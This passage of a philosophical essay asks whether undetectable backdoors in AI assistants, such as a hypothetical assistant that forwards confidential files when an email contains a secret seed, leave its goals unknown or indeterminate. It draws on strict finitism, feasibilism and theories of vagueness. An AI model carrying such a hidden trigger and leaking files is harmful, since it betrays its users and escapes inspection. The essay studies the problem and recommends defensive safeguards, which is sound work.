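This view is less extreme than the view that only observed behaviour counts. A trigger that an efficient search would reveal could still be part of a system's goals, even if nobody had run the search. The view excludes only differences that no efficient search could reveal.

But the conclusion does not describe a third category. If feasible interpreters all decide that A and B want to help their users, then both definitely have that goal, and B also has a fault. B's goals would be unsettled only if interpreters couldn't decide, which might happen if they knew that half of the supplier's assistants have triggers. Those interpreters would be just as undecided about A, so A's goals would be unsettled too. A's goals would then become settled if the supplier stopped selling backdoored assistants, even though nothing about A had changed.

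The second premise also depends on who counts as an interpreter. The supplier has the seed and can demonstrate the difference in seconds, and so could a short program with the seed written into it. The premise is true only if "a feasible interpreter" means a general method that must work on assistants with randomly chosen seeds. That is the right standard for a buyer choosing a method of inspection, but it is less clear why B's own goals should depend on how well a method works on other assistants.

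A comparison with arithmetic shows how much the argument depends on interpretationism. Recovering the forgotten prime factors of a large number may be infeasible, but nobody denies that there is a fact about what they are. Computational hardness alone therefore doesn't make anything indeterminate. An interpretationist can fairly reply that goals, unlike prime factors, depend on interpretation. But then the argument can persuade only people who already accept this and who also think that the interpreter must be computationally efficient.

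### Possible in principle and possible in practice

Philosophers of mathematics have debated a similar restriction for decades. Dummett's *Wang's Paradox* (1975) sets out the constructivist view that mathematical statements get their meaning from constructions we can carry out and recognize as proofs. Constructivists argue that we learn mathematical language by being trained in such constructions, and that this training could not give us an idea of truth that goes beyond every means of recognizing it.

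Intuitionists, the best-known constructivists, take "able" to mean able in principle, with unlimited time, while *strict finitists* take it to mean able in practice. Strict finitists point out that nobody ever learned mathematics by carrying out a construction too long to finish. On their view, the natural numbers include only those we can represent in practice, so a number such as 10 to the power 10¹⁰ would not qualify if it had to be written out as an ordinary numeral.

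The same reasoning could apply to goals. Although people learn to use the word "wants" by explaining behaviour they can observe, they also learn to say that someone "wanted the money all along" after a letter or a confession comes to light. They learn from the beginning that a goal can exist before anyone is able to discover it, so they could understand the claim that a system has a goal no feasible interpreter could detect. Disclosing the seed would reveal that goal, as the letter revealed the wish for money.

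Strict finitism has a more technical problem, which Dummett illustrates with this argument:

0 is small;
if n is small, then n + 1 is small;
therefore every number is small.

The conclusion is false if "small" means that someone could in practice write the number out, yet both premises look true. Dummett blames the rules that govern our use of such vague words. If we call one patch of colour red, the rules require us to call a second patch red when we can't see any difference between them. But a long enough series of patches, each indistinguishable from the next, leads from red to blue, so the rules contradict themselves. Dummett concludes that strict finitism is untenable because it relies on a notion of the same kind.

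Magidor (2007), in *Strict Finitism Refuted?*, argues that Dummett fails to show that strict finitism is inconsistent. Montesano Montessori, in *On the Coherence of Strict Finitism*, finds some of Magidor's objections unsuccessful but thinks that they still leave Dummett in a difficult position. Crispin Wright sketched a formal account of strict finitism in 1982, and Yamada (2026), in *Overview of Strict Finitistic Logic*, develops it into a full logic based on what people can construct and verify in practice. Strict finitism may therefore be coherent, but it still relies on a notion of practical possibility that has no clear boundary.

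The bold version would have the same problem. At 10¹⁸ guesses a second, a tester could search all the 84-bit seeds in about seven months, while searching all the 100-bit seeds would take about 40,000 years. The search doesn't become impractical at any particular length. If a third status began at some length, adding a single bit to the seed could change whether there was an ordinary fact about B's trigger.

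### Polynomial time as the limit

Gorbow and Linnebo try to avoid this problem with a view they call *feasibilism*. It allows any construction that a polynomial-time algorithm can carry out, so the number of steps allowed grows with the size of the input. A statement of the form "for every x there is a y related to it in a given way" counts as verified only if a single polynomial-time program can return a suitable y, with a proof, for any x.

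Under this rule, adding 1 to a number is always possible, so there is no largest number and Dummett's paradox doesn't arise. But the rule excludes some ordinary operations, such as computing 2ˣ. Writing 2ˣ in binary takes x + 1 digits, which is exponentially more than the number of digits in x, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute 2ˣ for every x.

The view has a precise formal version, which comes from work by Samuel Buss in the 1980s. It replaces ordinary induction, which moves from each number to the next, with a rule that works by halving:

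if φ(0), and φ(⌊x/2⌋) implies φ(x) for every x, then φ(x) holds for every x.

Here ⌊x/2⌋ is x divided by 2 and rounded down. Ordinary induction takes a million steps to get from 0 to 1,000,000, but this rule takes 20. The rule applies only to Σ₁ᵇ statements, which are roughly those whose truth can be checked in polynomial time given a short piece of evidence. Buss proved that the polynomial-time functions are exactly those that this system can define with such statements and prove to have a value for every input.

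Feasibilism would treat the two assistants differently if someone extended it to AI. "Some email makes this assistant forward files" is a Σ₁ᵇ statement, because a single email would establish it. "No email makes this assistant forward files" covers every possible email, and such statements generally have no short, checkable evidence unless NP equals coNP. Gorbow and Linnebo count only Σ₁ᵇ statements as meaningful, and their account does not cover instances of "p or not p" that go beyond this class.

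A feasibilist buyer could therefore decline to assert that every assistant either has a trigger or lacks one, without asserting that for some assistants there is no fact. Some intuitionists treat vagueness similarly and neither affirm nor deny that every borderline statement is true or false. Refusing to say whether there is a fact is probably the clearest form a third category could take. It differs both from saying that there is a fact we don't know and from saying that there is none.

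It has two weaknesses. First, it relies on Dummett's argument about meaning, which Gorbow and Linnebo are themselves sceptical of. They claim only that, if the argument works, it supports feasibilism rather than strict finitism.

The second is that polynomial time describes how effort grows over a whole family of problems, while B is a single program of a fixed size. For one program, even a search through 2¹²⁸ seeds takes a fixed number of steps, so feasibilism based on polynomial time can't rule out that search for B alone. A defender of the bold version could instead measure feasibility by what people can do in practice. That standard applies to B, but it lacks the sharp definition that polynomial growth provides.

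This difficulty doesn't refute the modest version. Many useful categories have vague boundaries, and nothing strange follows if ignorance becomes gradually harder to overcome as seeds get longer.

### A barrier that depends on the tester

Whether a question is intractable also depends on what testers have and know. A large quantum computer would break one of the assumptions behind known obfuscators, so an assistant hidden from ordinary computers might not be hidden from a quantum one. The supplier, who has the seed, faces no barrier. If intractability gave B's trigger a special status, the trigger would have that status for the buyer but not for the supplier, even though both were discussing the same program.

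Intractable discrimination is arguably relative to a class of testers, and every claim about it should then name that class. This would make it resemble ignorance, which is also relative, since one person can be ignorant of something that another person knows. The absence of a fact is different because it holds for everyone. If there is no smallest number of grains that makes a heap, nobody can know that number.

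The barrier also depends on unproved assumptions. If they are false, detecting the trigger was never intractable and people misclassified it, but that mistake wouldn't show that the category of intractable discrimination is unreal.

Some evidence of hardness doesn't rely on assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues cite earlier proofs about *statistical-query* methods, which use estimated averages over the data and include many standard techniques. These methods need more than polynomial work to solve problems closely related to the one behind the Fourier-feature backdoor, even though a polynomial number of samples contains enough information for a solution. The proofs don't cover every possible method, so the full claim still requires an assumption.

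But suppose someone published a fast algorithm for lattice problems. Testers would run it on the networks they already had and find some of the hidden keys. It would be natural to say that they had discovered which networks had backdoors, rather than that the algorithm had turned something unsettled into a fact.

### Sharp boundaries that nobody can locate

*Epistemicists* hold that even vague words have exact boundaries, which nobody can know. On their view, every person's childhood has a last day. Of the established theories, epistemicism comes closest to treating hidden triggers as ignorance.

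Wright (1995), in *The epistemic conception of vagueness*, argues that epistemicists should give us a reason to believe that the boundaries exist and explain why we can't locate them, or even have a clear idea of what locating one would be like.

Timothy Williamson answers the second demand by arguing that knowledge needs a *margin for error*. If you know that someone is a child at n days old, they must still be a child at n + 1 days, because otherwise you were right only by luck. So nobody can know which day is the last day of childhood. Williamson adds that the boundary depends on how very many speakers use the word, which makes it as unpredictable as the weather far in advance. *Précis of 'Vagueness'* (Williamson, 1997) presents this kind of explanation as strengthening the case for the epistemic view.

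A hidden trigger meets both of Wright's demands more easily. We have good reason to believe there is a boundary between emails that activate B and emails that don't, because the supplier put it there and B's code determines exactly where it falls. The security proof explains why testers can't find it. We also know what finding it would be like, since one email containing the seed would be enough.

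Here too, a buyer who guesses that B is backdoored is right only by luck, not knowledge, because they would have said the same about a clean assistant that looked no different. But somebody does know where B's boundary is, whereas nobody knows which day is the last of childhood. The example shows that a sharp boundary can be hidden from people who have a complete description of the thing that has it, but not that words like "child" have such boundaries.

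### When the world itself is unsettled

Barnes and Williams defend the opposite possibility, that some questions are unsettled because of how the world is. They don't think this can be explained in more basic terms, but they offer a way to reason about it. They consider every complete and consistent description of how things might be, and discard each one that definitely gets something wrong. If exactly one description is left, everything is settled, but if several are left and they disagree about p, it is indeterminate whether p.

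Their example is a foetus called Fred at an intermediate stage of development. They suppose that the world doesn't settle whether he has the mental capacities that would make him a person. Some of the remaining descriptions count Fred as a person, and others do not. Each says that he either is or isn't a person, so classical logic still holds even though it is unsettled which description is correct.

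B doesn't fit this model, because its weights settle whether it has a trigger. A tester who has the weights can't feasibly rule out either the description on which B has a trigger or the one on which it doesn't, but the second is inconsistent. The weights imply that B will forward files when it receives the seed, so a description that lists them and denies this contradicts itself. Barnes and Williams allow only consistent descriptions, even if exposing a contradiction might take 2¹²⁸ steps, so only the description with the trigger is left.

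This model could still apply to B's goals. Two consistent descriptions might agree on all of B's weights and responses but disagree about whether B wants to leak files. That would require the physical facts to leave B's goals undetermined, and computational hardness is no reason to think they do.

A simpler explanation is that the word "wants" is imprecise, so "B wants to leak files" is true on some acceptable ways of making the word exact and false on others. It may be difficult to choose between these explanations. *How Barnes and Williams have failed to present an intelligible ontic theory of vagueness* (2015) objects that someone who blames all vagueness on language could accept everything in Barnes and Williams's account, because the "worlds" in that account are only sets of sentences.

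### Sorting the cases

The six kinds of case in the earlier sections give different answers to three questions:

| Case | Is there a fact? | Would some test settle it? | Is that test feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret trigger: does some hidden input activate a backdoor? | Yes | Yes, one query with the trigger | With the key, yes. Without it, no, unless the tester can read the check in the code |
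| Tampered coins: did the trainer alter the random numbers to fit a secret vector? | Yes | Yes, a search for the vector | With the key, yes. Without it, no, if the hardness assumptions hold |
| One altered output: did the attacker change the answer on this input? | Yes | Yes, relearning the function and taking a vote | Not for all circuits, if obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
| Statistically close models: did the trainer plant the colliding vector? | Yes, about the model's history | Not from the weights, but training records might | Yes, if trustworthy records exist |
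| Rival explanations: which algorithm does the network use? | Disputed | None of the tests that the method allows | The tests are feasible in tiny networks, but the rivals all pass |
| Encrypted mind: what is it thinking? | Yes, if such a program can think | Yes, decryption | With the key, yes. Without it, no, if the encryption is secure |

The tampered coins and the altered output are clear cases of intractable discrimination. The secret trigger also counts if obfuscation hides it, but not if it is a plain signature check that testers can read. The encrypted mind counts as long as the physical facts determine its thoughts.

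Whether a question has an answer is separate from how hard the answer is to find, and almost any combination is possible. It is therefore misleading to place intractability halfway between ignorance and the absence of a fact, as the other two cases show. With the planted vector, there is certainly a fact, but even unlimited computation on the weights would not reliably reveal it. With the rival explanations, the tests take very little computation, but there may be no fact.

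Small changes can also move a case from one row to another. If Christiano and colleagues had let the attacker see the trigger before choosing the original function, it could have been purely a historical fact which function came first, as with the planted vector.

The modest version of the proposal remains useful because each kind of case calls for a different response. People can look for more evidence when they don't know something, but if there is no fact to find, they can stop looking and choose a convention. If they confuse the two, they may give up on a question that has an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it sounds pointless to ask where a snake's tail begins, although an anatomist can find the answer by following the ribs. Many physicists stopped asking whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question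 as having no answer.

A buyer who decided that there was no fact about B's trigger would make a similar mistake, and might give B access to files that it could leak. Treating the trigger as an ordinary unknown could instead lead the buyer to spend years on tests that, according to the theorem, will fail. It is better to use safeguards that don't depend on detecting the trigger, either by requiring verified training with trusted random numbers before buying an assistant, or by keeping confidential files away from one whose origin nobody can check.
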